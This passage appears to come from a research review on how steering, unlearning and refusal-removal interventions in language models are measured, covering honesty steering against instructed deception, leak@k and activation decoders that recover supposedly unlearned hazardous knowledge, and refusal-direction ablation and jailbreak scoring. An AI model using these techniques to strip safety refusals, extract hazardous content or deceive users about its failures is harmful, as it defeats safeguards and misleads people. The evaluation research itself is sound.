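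The larger uncertainty is in the judge's scores, which Raj didn't check against human ratings. Some responses can be hard to score. In one published example, Llama 3.1 under negative refusal steering was asked how to avoid paying taxes. It began "I can't provide information on that" and then listed ordinary advice on deductions and tax-efficient investments. The refusal-token score and a phrase match would both count this as a refusal, but a judge has to decide how much the opening matters given the advice that follows.

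### Steering for honesty

Researchers who measure honesty with a forced choice also have to decide what the options stand for. In the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a model can pick the false statement through a factual error, without being dishonest. Steering that raises the score may therefore have made the model more honest or helped it recall the right fact.

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) tests steering on everyday moral dilemmas rather than questions of fact. Its method trains a small adjustment to the model's weights from pairs of prompts that differ only in the words "honest" and "dishonest". Clark measured the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" on 1,360 dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. On Gemma 3 1B, steering flipped 29.9% of the answers on honesty, and 1.9% flipped the wrong way. It also flipped 47.0% of the answers to control questions about things like arithmetic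 and favourite colours, whose answers should have stayed the same. The method still scores 31.2 on Clark's combined measure, which penalises such flips, against 13.0 for carefully engineered prompts.

In OLMo 3 7B Think, going from full negative to full positive steering moved the honesty items by 0.8 in log-odds and the arithmetic control items by 1.0, so it is hard to read the shift as a change in honesty. Even if only the honesty items had moved, the result would concern the model's opinion of honesty rather than its behavior, since a model can say that white lies are wrong and still lie about its own work.

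Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested that second kind of honesty in free text in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a role and a specific failure from an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asked about the failure. They instructed the model to report truthfully in one version of the prompt and to deflect in the other. They gave a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, the information that Llama should disclose. The judge scored honesty from 0 to 100, counting omissions as dishonest, and scored coherence separately.

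The model scored 24 for honesty when told to deflect and 93 when told to be truthful. The simplest form of steering, which adds the same vector at every token, raised the score under the instruction to deflect from 24 to 75. Two selective methods intervene only at tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. Moving those activations to a fixed target raised the score to 77, and reflecting them across the boundary raised it to 62. Coherence was 94 without steering and between 87 and 89 with it.

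These effects in written answers are large, so the weak results for hallucination and refusal don't mean that steering generally fails in free text. Herbster and colleagues used a model about ten times the size of Raj's, and their study differs in almost everything else that could matter. One difference that seems especially relevant is that they built the direction from the model's own full-length honest and dishonest replies, and chose the layer and strength by judging written answers. Their training data and test therefore had the same format, as in a forced-choice study, but that format was free text.

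It is less clear what the steering changed. All the scores above come from steering both the prompt and the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, honesty reached just 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction's effect before the model starts to write. If so, steering may raise honesty partly by keeping the model from processing the instruction to deflect, rather than by making the model resist it.

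They also ran the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's statements with the model's own beliefs, so better recall of facts shouldn't raise the score. The share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the fixed-target method, 77.1% with the uniform one and 75.5% with the reflecting one.

The fixed-target method gave the best honesty result on MASK but cut accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, from 82.2% to 65.8%. The reflecting method lost only about three points. A test that scores true statements would have combined the gain in honesty with the loss of knowledge, so the result would have depended on the questions. The coherence score showed little sign of the loss because it rates how well a reply reads.

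Herbster and colleagues also had models play *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the rest of the crew. When they steered the impostors towards honesty, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the fixed-target method and to 80% with the reflecting method. They left out uniform steering so they could attribute the change to honesty rather than to worse play. But the fixed-target method lost more on MMLU than uniform steering did, so the reflecting method's 80% is the safer figure.

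In a further test, how far steering appeared to undo the effects of fine-tuning depended on the measure. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice made it misbehave on unrelated questions too and lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the fixed-target method then raised that score to 79.4%, well above the original model's. On a separate set of questions, fine-tuning had raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and the same steering reduced it only to 24.2%.

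### Combining behaviour with quality

If steering can change a behaviour and damage the reply at the same time, a test of written answers needs a rule for weighing the two. Herbster and colleagues used a threshold, choosing the settings with the highest honesty or compassion score that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, combined the scores instead. Their benchmark steers Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models answer ordinary instructions. A judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

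score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the question scores 2, 0 and 2, so its overall score is zero rather than the average of 1.33.

Simple steering looks weak by this measure. Adding the difference between two average activations, which is close to CAA, scored 0.239 out of 2 on average, while a written prompt asking for the concept scored 0.894. Stronger steering always made replies less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier of the layers tested, the concept score rose and then fell as steering got stronger. A benchmark that measured only the concept would therefore often favour settings that a user would find useless.

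AxBench provides little direct evidence about refusal or honesty. Its concepts are mostly topics, and it can require a model to mention a bridge in an answer about cooking. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) object that the benchmark requires the concept even where it makes no sense, and that it has no clear measure of whether steering changed only what was intended. They reviewed 12 steering methods and benchmarks and found that five checked coherence, three checked performance on standard tests and four checked neither. In their own experiments, steering against excessive refusal left general abilities and the refusal of plainly harmful requests largely intact, but it made the models much easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts.

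Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measure side effects on other behaviours. They steer a model for harmfulness, hallucination or bias and then run it on 17 datasets, some scored by searching the reply for the right option and others by a judge model. They summarise side effects as "entanglement", the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target:

entanglement = √( average of (steered score − original score)² )

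Squaring removes the sign, so an unexpected improvement adds as much as an equally large loss.

"Hallucination" covers several behaviours, so it helps to test more than one. In Llama 3.1 8B, CAA improved accuracy on questions about Wikipedia facts by 50% relative to the unsteered model, but made the model less consistent with a text it had been given. Steering hardly changed the factual answers in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. A study that tested Llama on only one kind of question could have reported either success or failure, depending on which kind it used.

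SteeringSafety does not rate fluency, and Herbster and colleagues criticise it for never checking whether steered text is coherent. This could distort some of its scores. For sycophancy and similar habits, it reports the share of replies that don't show the behaviour, and a garbled reply would probably count as one of those. As an indirect safeguard, Siu and colleagues by default reject directions that change the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts too much. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled, so a next-token score can help detect side effects even where it measures the target behaviour poorly.

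Ratings of single replies can also miss repetition across turns. In five-turn conversations about a concealed failure, Herbster and colleagues found that all their methods kept honesty and coherence close to those of the honest model. But uniform steering made the model repeat its earlier sentences noticeably more, which they detected only by comparing the text of different turns.

### When the model reasons first

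Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so steering can act on the reasoning, the answer or both. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 requests that the model normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal and had a safety classifier label the final answers. They chose a classifier because phrase matching found only 36% of the refusals in a set of 50 replies they had labelled by hand.

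Steering changed fewer than half of the answers when the model kept the reasoning it had written before steering and rewrote only the answer. It changed most answers when the reasoning was removed, and nearly all when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. When steering was switched off but the model was given the reasoning it had written under steering, about half of the answers still changed. The steering direction could therefore look weak or very strong depending on what reasoning, if any, came before the answer.

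These results come from one small model with one greedy answer per request, and Yang and colleagues didn't establish which parts of the reasoning affected the answer. But the mechanism should apply to any reply long enough for early words to affect later ones. When the reasoning is fixed, the steered model continues from text it wouldn't have written, and that text pulls it back towards its usual behaviour. The prewritten continuations of Pres and colleagues have the same weakness. The model scores each token after earlier tokens that GPT-4 generated, so an effect that would build up over a reply can't develop.

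## Unlearning: one answer, many samples and internal traces

Researchers can switch steering off at any time, but unlearning is meant to last. A test of unlearning can support the claim that the model won't disclose the material to its users, or the claim that the material is gone from the model. The first may be enough for a company that offers a model only through its website, because users see only sampled text. A company that publishes the weights needs the second, since anyone who downloads them can train the model further or read its activations.

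### The usual scores

Most of the language-model experiments in this section use one of three benchmarks. TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget some, often the 400 about 20 of the authors. The news part of MUSE uses BBC articles and tests whether the model can continue an article word for word or answer questions about it. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. TOFU and MUSE have a retrained reference, a model trained without the material to be forgotten, but WMDP does not.

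Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, describes the scores that TOFU uses. One is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length. The researcher feeds the model the question and the reference answer, and records the probability of each of the answer's T tokens given everything before it. The score is the geometric mean:

answer probability = exp( (1/T) Σ log p(token t) )

The model generates no text in this test, and every token counts equally. Suppose an answer has three predictable tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and one token that states the fact, with a probability of 0.01. The score is 0.29, although the model would hardly ever produce the fact.

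Another score measures the word overlap between the greedy reply and the reference answer. It is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, divided by the length of the reference. This too can mislead when the answer is a full sentence. Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example of a model that said a fictitious author wrote fantasy when the right answer was historical fiction. The rest of the sentence matched, so the overlap was 0.8. On TOFU they therefore used an entailment score, which is 1 if a second model classifies the reply as implying the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

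TOFU's third score, the Truth Ratio, compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) computes it as p(right) / (p(right) + p(wrong)), using the length-adjusted probabilities. It is a forced choice between whole sentences.

Lee and colleagues tested how well such scores distinguish models that have seen the material from models that haven't. They took 30 small Llama models trained on data that included the 20 authors and 30 trained without them. For each score they computed the AUROC, the chance that a random model from the first group scores higher than a random one from the second, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.72 for word overlap, 0.82 for answer probability and 0.95 for the Truth Ratio. The Truth Ratio, a forced-choice score, therefore did best among the scores that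 use only a model's outputs, even though forced choice predicted free text poorly in the steering studies. That makes sense because the task here is to detect knowledge rather than to predict what a user will read.

The standard score on WMDP is accuracy, and the option letter with the highest logit counts as the model's answer. Guessing gives 25%, so researchers usually treat a fall to about that level as successful unlearning.

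A model can do well on any of these scores and still be unusable. After Yang's own unlearning method, one model answered a question about an author's birthplace by repeating "Honorable member" over and over. Yang counts meaningless text, invented answers and evasive answers as signs that unlearning worked.

### The worst of k answers

A greedy reply supports the claim of no disclosure only for users who get that one reply. People who use a chat assistant normally get sampled replies, and they can ask again. If each sampled reply to a question discloses the fact with probability p, one reply is clean with probability 1 − p, and k independent replies are all clean with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

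P(at least one leak in k replies) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.01, this is 0.01 for one reply, 0.15 for 16 and 0.72 for 128.

The measure that Reisizadeh and colleagues call leak@k extends this to any score S between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more disclosure:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, S_k) ]

It is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. With a yes-or-no score such as entailment, the highest score is 1 if any reply leaks and 0 otherwise, so the definition reduces to the formula above, averaged over the questions. With a graded score such as word overlap, the expected highest score equals the integral, over thresholds τ from 0 to 1, of the probability that at least one reply scores τ or more.

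The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw k replies and keep the worst. That gives the right value on average, but it varies a lot from run to run. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead drew n = 200 replies per question and averaged over every possible set of k among them. If c of the n replies leak, the estimate is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of sets of k replies that contain no leak. With k = 128, the estimate is 0 if none of the 200 replies leaks, 0.64 if one does and 0.87 if two do. The estimate is therefore rough for a single question with rare leaks, but these jumps largely average out over 400 questions. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure 25 times for one model, the standard deviation at k = 128 was below 0.007.

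Averaging over replies, instead of taking the worst, can hide the effect of sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues looked at a model unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely than they were originally. Its greedy replies leaked on 19% of the TOFU questions, and with sampling the average leak rate was 20.5%. The two rates are close because opposite changes nearly cancelled out. With sampling, the questions that were clean under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of replies, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

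The sampling settings matter as much as the number of attempts, k. Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the model draws a token, and top-p limits the draw to the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. On TOFU, leakage barely rose with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. At that setting, the model always picks the most probable token if its probability is above 0.2, so 128 samples are mostly copies of the greedy reply. With top-p at 1, leakage rose clearly even at a temperature of 0.2. A claim of no disclosure therefore holds only for the settings and number of attempts tested, and a provider who lets users change the settings can't rely on a test at the defaults.

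### How much of the leakage is guessing

These are the TOFU results with temperature and top-p both at 1, so the samples come from the model's unmodified probabilities. BLUR-NPO, LoUK and GradDiff are other unlearning methods, and "original" is the model before unlearning.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
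| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods provide only an illusion of forgetting. Taking the worst of 128 replies raises the score for NPO from 0.206 to 0.745, but it also raises the score for the retrained reference, which has nothing to forget, from 0.169 to 0.622. The rise for NPO is therefore weaker support for their conclusion than it appears. Some questions have a yes-or-no answer, and others ask for something like a genre, which a model with no knowledge of the author will eventually guess correctly. The entailment model may also make mistakes, and each of the 128 replies is another chance for a false alarm.

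The same thing happens on MUSE. One question asks for the new number of a Polish bus route formerly numbered 666. The retrained model's greedy reply was nonsense, but the worst of its 64 samples contained the right number, 669. Since the question mentions 666, a nearby number is a natural guess.

It is fairer to judge each method by where its score falls between the two references. At k = 1, NPO's score is 31% of the way from the retrained model to the original, and at k = 128 it is 47% of the way. Repeated sampling therefore reveals more remaining knowledge than a single reply does, but the difference is much smaller than the raw rise in score suggests. Very large values of k don't help with this comparison, because every model's score approaches 1. The gap between the original and the retrained model is widest at k = 32, where it is 0.283, and then narrows.

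When a model is guessing, a correct reply may not disclose the answer to a user. To find the worst reply, the researchers compare all 128 with the right answer, but a user who doesn't know the answer might have no way to choose between them. Leak@k doesn't distinguish this case from riskier ones, where the right answer recurs more often than any wrong one, the user can check it, or the output is a recognisable copy of a protected text.

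Whether an unlearned model appears to leak more than the reference, a retrained model, can also depend on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, BLUR-NPO leaked on 9.5% of questions and the retrained model on 8.3%, a difference of about five questions. With sampling, the average was 11.1% for BLUR-NPO and 16.8% for the retrained model. Greedy decoding missed about half of the retrained model's correct guesses, so BLUR-NPO looked slightly worse when it actually discloses less.

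A model that scores below the retrained model discloses less, but the lower score isn't evidence that the information was removed more thoroughly. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method that repeatedly samples replies from the model and trains it against those that leak. It scores 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.041 at k = 128. The method uses the same entailment score to pick the leaking replies, so it directly optimises what the table measures. It also produces a model that avoids right answers far more consistently than an ignorant one would. If a model never gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question, a user who samples it repeatedly can infer that answer.

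Reisizadeh and colleagues write that the ranking of methods stays the same as k changes in almost all cases. LoUK and BLUR-NPO are an exception. LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO at k = 1 and slightly less at k = 64, but at k = 128 it leaks more by 0.05, well beyond the sampling noise. On MUSE, the order of BLUR-NPO and the researchers' own method also reverses, with scores of 0.12 and 0.15 at k = 1 but 0.79 and 0.68 at k = 128.

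Such reversals can occur because sampling one reply per question measures a model's average leak rate, whereas sampling many measures the share of questions on which it leaks at least once. A model that leaks 5% of the time on every question scores 0.05 at k = 1 and almost 1 at k = 128, while one that always leaks on 11% of questions and never on the rest scores 0.11 at both. LoUK's leaks seem to be rarer but spread over more questions.

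A summary of the curve can also miss this. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit each curve with the formula 1 − (1 − L₁)k^(−γ), where L₁ is the score at k = 1 and γ describes how fast leakage grows. Their fitted values imply scores at k = 128 of 0.52 for LoUK and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO, but the measured scores are 0.60 and 0.55, so the fit reverses the order of the two methods.

### The model that stayed at 26%

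On WMDP's biology questions, NPO looks completely successful. The model's accuracy was 26% under greedy decoding and stayed there for every k and sampling setting. RMU, another unlearning method, pushes the model's activations on the unwanted material towards a random direction. The model trained with RMU got more answers right as k grew.

If the model were merely ignorant, its score would rise with more attempts. A model that guessed at random from four options each time would choose the right one at least once in eight attempts on 90% of the questions. A score that stays at 26% suggests that the model isn't choosing between the options in any normal way.

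Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this by adding a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the original model 12.4%. They ranked the options by the probability of their full text instead of their letter, so these figures come from a slightly different procedure than the 26%. But the difference between the NPO model and the original is far too large for the scoring rule alone to explain.

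They then removed the options and let the model write freely. It replaced key terms with strings of symbols or produced gibberish, and one reply drifted into a request for a product description of a kitchen appliance. A judge model found no leakage. Reisizadeh and colleagues call this over-forgetting, but they also say the replies demonstrate that NPO effectively removes the knowledge. The replies show only that the model disclosed nothing in this test, because a model that can't write coherently about a subject will disclose nothing whether or not it still holds the information.

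Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss a disclosure. In another example from the same tests, the RMU model chose a wrong option, which counts as forgetting, but its written answer still contained relevant information. A low accuracy score therefore doesn't show that a model won't disclose information, unless users can only get option letters from it.

### When the right answer becomes more likely

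Answer probability and generated text can move in opposite directions. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, tried to make a small Qwen model worse at certain kinds of maths problem without harming its other abilities. The model had acquired part of its skill through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The researchers compared updating all of its weights with a milder update to selected attention weights only. For each of 150 problems, they checked the greedy answer and measured the average log-probability per token of a reference solution and of the short final answer.

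| Update | Correct answers | Log-probability of the solution | Log-probability of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 150 | – | – |
| Selected weights | 37 of 150 | down 0.012 | up 0.078 |
| All weights | 22 of 150 | down 0.143 | up 0.975 |

The update to all weights halved the number of correct answers while making each token of the correct final answer about 2.7 times as probable. A researcher who measured only the final answer's probability would conclude that the model knew the answers better than before. The pattern also held within individual problems. After the milder update, the model failed eight problems it had previously solved, and in all eight the solution became less probable but the final answer did not.

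Zhou and colleagues don't explain the rise. One plausible reason is that the model is given the reference solution before the final answer. If that solution already gives the result as 12, the model only has to repeat it. When the model generates its own answer, it has to produce the solution first, and the update damaged its ability to do that.

The fall in correct answers isn't clear evidence of unlearning either, because the update to all weights also cut the score on a set of school maths problems from 188 to 172 out of 256. At a slightly higher learning rate, the model got none of the 150 target problems right, a perfect forgetting score, but it solved only 13 of the 256 school problems. The study covers mathematical skill in small models, so the effect may be weaker for facts with short answers, where there is no long solution to supply the missing steps.

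### Reading the activations

To support a claim of removal, researchers have to look for the material inside the model, because outputs can't settle the matter. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this, based on how much moving along a direction in the final activations changes the logits. If the movement adds the same amount to every logit, softmax cancels it and the output stays the same, whatever information the direction carries. More generally, if moving one unit changes the logits by at most ε, apart from a shared constant, the output can reveal at most ε² × Var(μ) about the material, where μ is the signal stored along that direction. The amount of information in the activations doesn't depend on ε, so it can be large even when the output reveals nothing. The proof shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that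 unlearning produces one.

To find out, they trained a decoder for each layer. A decoder turns the layer's activations into logits, so it can produce an answer without the later layers. They trained the decoders on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested them on the other 20%. On MUSE, several unlearned models reproduced almost nothing of the articles in their own output, but the decoders recovered a considerable amount from earlier layers. Asked what year someone had hosted a stag party, the NPO model answered 2004, while a decoder three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

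They found the same on WMDP. Replies from models unlearned with NPO and two other methods had judge scores near zero, yet decoders recovered substantial hazardous content from the models' activations. The NPO model here probably isn't the one that stayed at 26%, because the paper cites an accuracy of 42.5% for NPO. But the result shows that a model unlearned with NPO can retain hazardous knowledge that doesn't appear in its replies. The new decoders also recovered a lot of hazardous content from RMU, which had looked good when earlier researchers tested its layers with linear probes and multiple-choice questions.

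The decoder results have the same gap as the first reading of leak@k, because the paper reports no decoder scores for a retrained reference. The decoder has one weight for each pair of vocabulary token and activation entry, or more than 100 million weights for Llama 2 7B. On TOFU, a random split would put questions about the same 20 authors in both the training and test sets, so the decoder could learn a good deal about them before the test. Some of its success may therefore come from its own training. Some may also come from guessing, since a year in a news story is easier to guess than a whole paragraph of the article. A probe's output also may not show what the model itself uses, which is a problem in lie detection too.

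Lee and colleagues avoid training a decoder and build the retrained reference into the score. They use activation patching between three models: the full model, which knows the material, the retrained one and the unlearned one. The method has four steps:

1. Run the full model on a question and its answer, and record the log-probability of the tokens that carry the fact.
2. Replace the activations at one layer with those of the retrained model, and measure how far the log-probability falls. Call this fall Δ₁. It shows how much the full model knows at that layer and the retrained model doesn't.
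3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations to get Δ₂.
4. Divide Δ₂ by Δ₁, limit the result to the range from 0 to 1, and average over all layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ₁.

A score of 1 means that the full model can recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations no better than from those of a model that never saw the fact. A score of 0 means that the full model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations. In the test with 60 models, this score had an AUROC of 0.97, the highest of the 20 measures compared.

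The score is especially informative for methods that train a model to answer "I don't know". One such model, fine-tuned by Lee and colleagues, scored 0.076 overall. It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions, but below 0.05 on names, titles and every other kind of fact. By this measure, the model kept nearly all of the knowledge, even though users would see it answer "I don't know".

Internal measures can also give conflicting results. The logit lens applies the full model's final decoding step directly to a layer's activations. For one fact in another model, it gave an erasure score of 0.801, while patching gave 0.209. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can rotate or distort the activations so that a fixed decoder can no longer extract the fact, although the full model's later layers can still process it. The two methods gave identical scores at the last layer, where there are no later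 layers to process the activations.

Patching can also mislead because its score can't exceed 1, which gives a model with wrecked activations the same result as one that has forgotten cleanly. A model that writes gibberish could score very well, so the score should be paired with a test of general ability. Lee and colleagues tested the score only on TOFU, and ran the main comparison on a model with one billion parameters.

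It also needs a retrained model, which a company with a large commercial model will rarely have. Without one, researchers can skip the second step and use Δ₂ alone. Across 150 unlearned models, Δ₂ alone gave almost the same ranking as the full measure, with a correlation of 0.994. Researchers can use it to compare how much two methods erased, but they can't tell from it whether either method erased enough.

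A simple comparison of activations is a poor substitute. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) measured how closely the internal representations of image classifiers resembled those of ten retrained models. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. On images of the forgotten class, retrained models scored about 0.80 against each other. A classifier unlearned with a method called SCRUB never recognised that class, but it scored only 0.52 against the retrained models, lower than the original model's 0.58.

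Yong and colleagues conclude that output scores overestimate unlearning. Their result shows that the unlearned classifiers differ from retrained ones, but the difference may not be leftover knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' test on language models, CKA distinguished models that had seen the material from those that hadn't with an AUROC of only 0.65.

### Relearning

A more direct test of removal is to train the unlearned model on a little of the forgotten material and measure how quickly it recovers the rest. If the knowledge is gone, the model should take about as long as one retrained without that material.

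Yong and colleagues made this comparison with their image classifiers, using five images of the forgotten class. They counted the rounds of training until a classifier recognised at least 90% of new images of that class:

| Model | Runs that recovered | Rounds needed | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
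| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than any retrained model and remained usable, which is good evidence that they had kept some information about the class. SCRUB recovered fastest, but by then it got every other class wrong. It may have learned to give the same answer to everything, so its fast recovery is little evidence that it had kept information about the class.

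For language models, the evidence from relearning is less complete. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten MUSE articles. This raised the word overlap between the NPO model's continuations and the originals from 0.3 to 41.5 out of 100, compared with 56.3 for the model before unlearning. Such fast recovery would be a serious problem for anyone who publishes weights.

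But the comparison doesn't include a retrained model, so some of the text may be newly learned. Models unlearned with two other methods ended at 73.2 and 78.9, far above the original model's score before any unlearning. Recovery alone can't explain scores higher than the original's, so these models must have learned some of the text during the 75 steps. On TOFU, the same number of steps raised the NPO model's score only from 18.6 to 20.4, so the size of the effect is uncertain even for a single method.

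Lee and colleagues put 150 unlearned models, and a retrained model for comparison, through one round of relearning on TOFU. In the models that had passed as unlearned on word overlap, the overlap rose much faster than in the retrained model. Some of the knowledge had evidently survived unlearning without appearing in the greedy replies.

Relearning faster than a retrained model is therefore evidence against removal, while relearning slowly is weaker evidence for it. The Amnesiac classifier never recovered, although most of the retrained ones did, and its representation of the forgotten class was very different from theirs (CKA 0.09). Relearning was harder for it than for a model that had never seen the class, so its training had a lasting effect other than removal.

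## Removing refusal: missing refusal phrases against harmful answers

Researchers who remove refusal from a model have to show that it now answers requests it used to turn down. A model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer, and a measure that detects one of these changes can miss the other.

Phrase matching and harm judges classify replies differently when they are neither plain refusals nor plain harmful answers, such as soft refusals that avoid the usual stock phrases, disclaimers followed by compliance, and garbled text.

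### Two scores for the same replies

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in 13 chat models and gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They scored every completion with both their phrase list and Llama Guard 2, and reported both results. Ablation lowered both the refusal rate and the share of completions judged safe.

They used both scores because phrase matching detects memorised refusals but doesn't show whether a completion is coherent or harmful. Two of their replies described earlier show that the scores can disagree in either direction:

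| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a refusal phrase | An ordinary refusal | "I cannot", then an outline of the thing refused |
| Contains no refusal phrase | "I'm happy to help!", then a correction of the claim that the Earth is flat | A harmful answer |

Another of their examples also belongs in the bottom left cell. An edited Gemma 7B was asked for a tutorial on making a bomb and described something close to a bath bomb. Neither score distinguishes this reply, which went along with the request but contained nothing dangerous, from the flat-Earth reply, which corrected the user.

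Two averages side by side also don't show how often the scores disagree on individual replies. If a is the share of completions without a refusal phrase and h is the share that the judge labels unsafe, the share with both properties lies between these limits:

max(0, a + h − 1) and min(a, h)

If a is 0.9 and h is 0.8, the overlap is between 0.7 and 0.8. If both are 0.5, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The averages are therefore least informative about the overlap when an intervention works on only some requests.

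Arditi and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, adding the refusal direction to make models refuse harmless requests. The harm judge is of little use here. A list of yoga's benefits and a refusal to give one are both safe, so only a measure of refusal can detect the change.

### Willingness and quality in one score

The bath bomb example shows why it helps to measure how good an answer is as well as whether the model tried to give one. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a benchmark that measures both. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and an "empty" jailbreak produces a useless answer.

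A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal (r is 1 if so and 0 if not) and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the published score as:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0 whatever its other ratings. A non-refusal scores 1 if both qualities get the top rating, 0.5 if both get a middle rating, and 0 if both get the lowest rating, which is 1. This makes the score stricter than phrase matching, because a reply gets no credit just for not refusing.

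*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* compared automated evaluators with human labellers and found that earlier evaluators greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. This was partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. Techniques that damage the model can therefore score best on a measure of willingness alone.

Removing refusal doesn't always cause that damage. Arditi and colleagues found that most of their edited models scored about the same as before on tests of knowledge, science questions and school maths. Accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, but its questions cover topics like misinformation and stereotypes, so the test partly overlaps with refusal. The StrongREJECT score measures the quality of a model's answers to harmful requests, which none of these tests do.

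The score has its own weaknesses. A detailed and confident answer can be convincing without being correct. The refusal term, r, is also all or nothing, so a reply that begins "I cannot" and then gives a full outline scores 0 if the judge sets r to 1, but could score close to 1 if the judge sets r to 0.

Replies that don't refuse but may not help are also the hardest to judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested several evaluators on two datasets, one of which excluded refusals and focused on ambiguous replies. StrongREJECT did well on both, but evaluators' precision, the share of replies labelled successful that were in fact successful, dropped on the ambiguous set. Refusals that an evaluator correctly rejects don't affect precision, so the drop means the evaluators wrongly passed more replies for each one they correctly passed.

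### A control with two verdicts

The choice of measure also affects how researchers interpret a control, an intervention that isn't supposed to remove refusal. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for small groups of units inside a model that produce refusals, then switched them off to see whether the refusals stopped. Since switching off many units might damage any model, they also switched off an equal number of randomly chosen units in each part of the network. If the selected units are special, switching off the random ones should affect refusal much less.

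Yu and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set. A classifier checked the first 150 characters (roughly 25 words) of each reply for refusal, and Llama Guard 3 classified the replies as harmful or not. The Llama and Qwen models were base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. Even so, they refused more than half of the requests.

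| Model | Measure | Intact | Selected units off | Random units off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Explicit refusals | 55.35% | 0.00% | 37.74% |
| | Judged harmful | 48.43% | 91.19% | 49.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Explicit refusals | 61.01% | 0.63% | 22.64% |
| | Judged harmful | 32.70% | 88.68% | 64.15% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Explicit refusals | 35.85% | 0.63% | 42.14% |
| | Judged harmful | 42.14% | 88.05% | 35.22% |

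The two measures lead to different conclusions about the Llama control. The control lowered the refusal rate by 17.6 percentage points, about a third of the drop from the selected units, so some of the main result could be general damage. But it raised the share of harmful answers by only 0.6 points, compared with 42.8 for the selected units, which makes the selected units look almost solely responsible.

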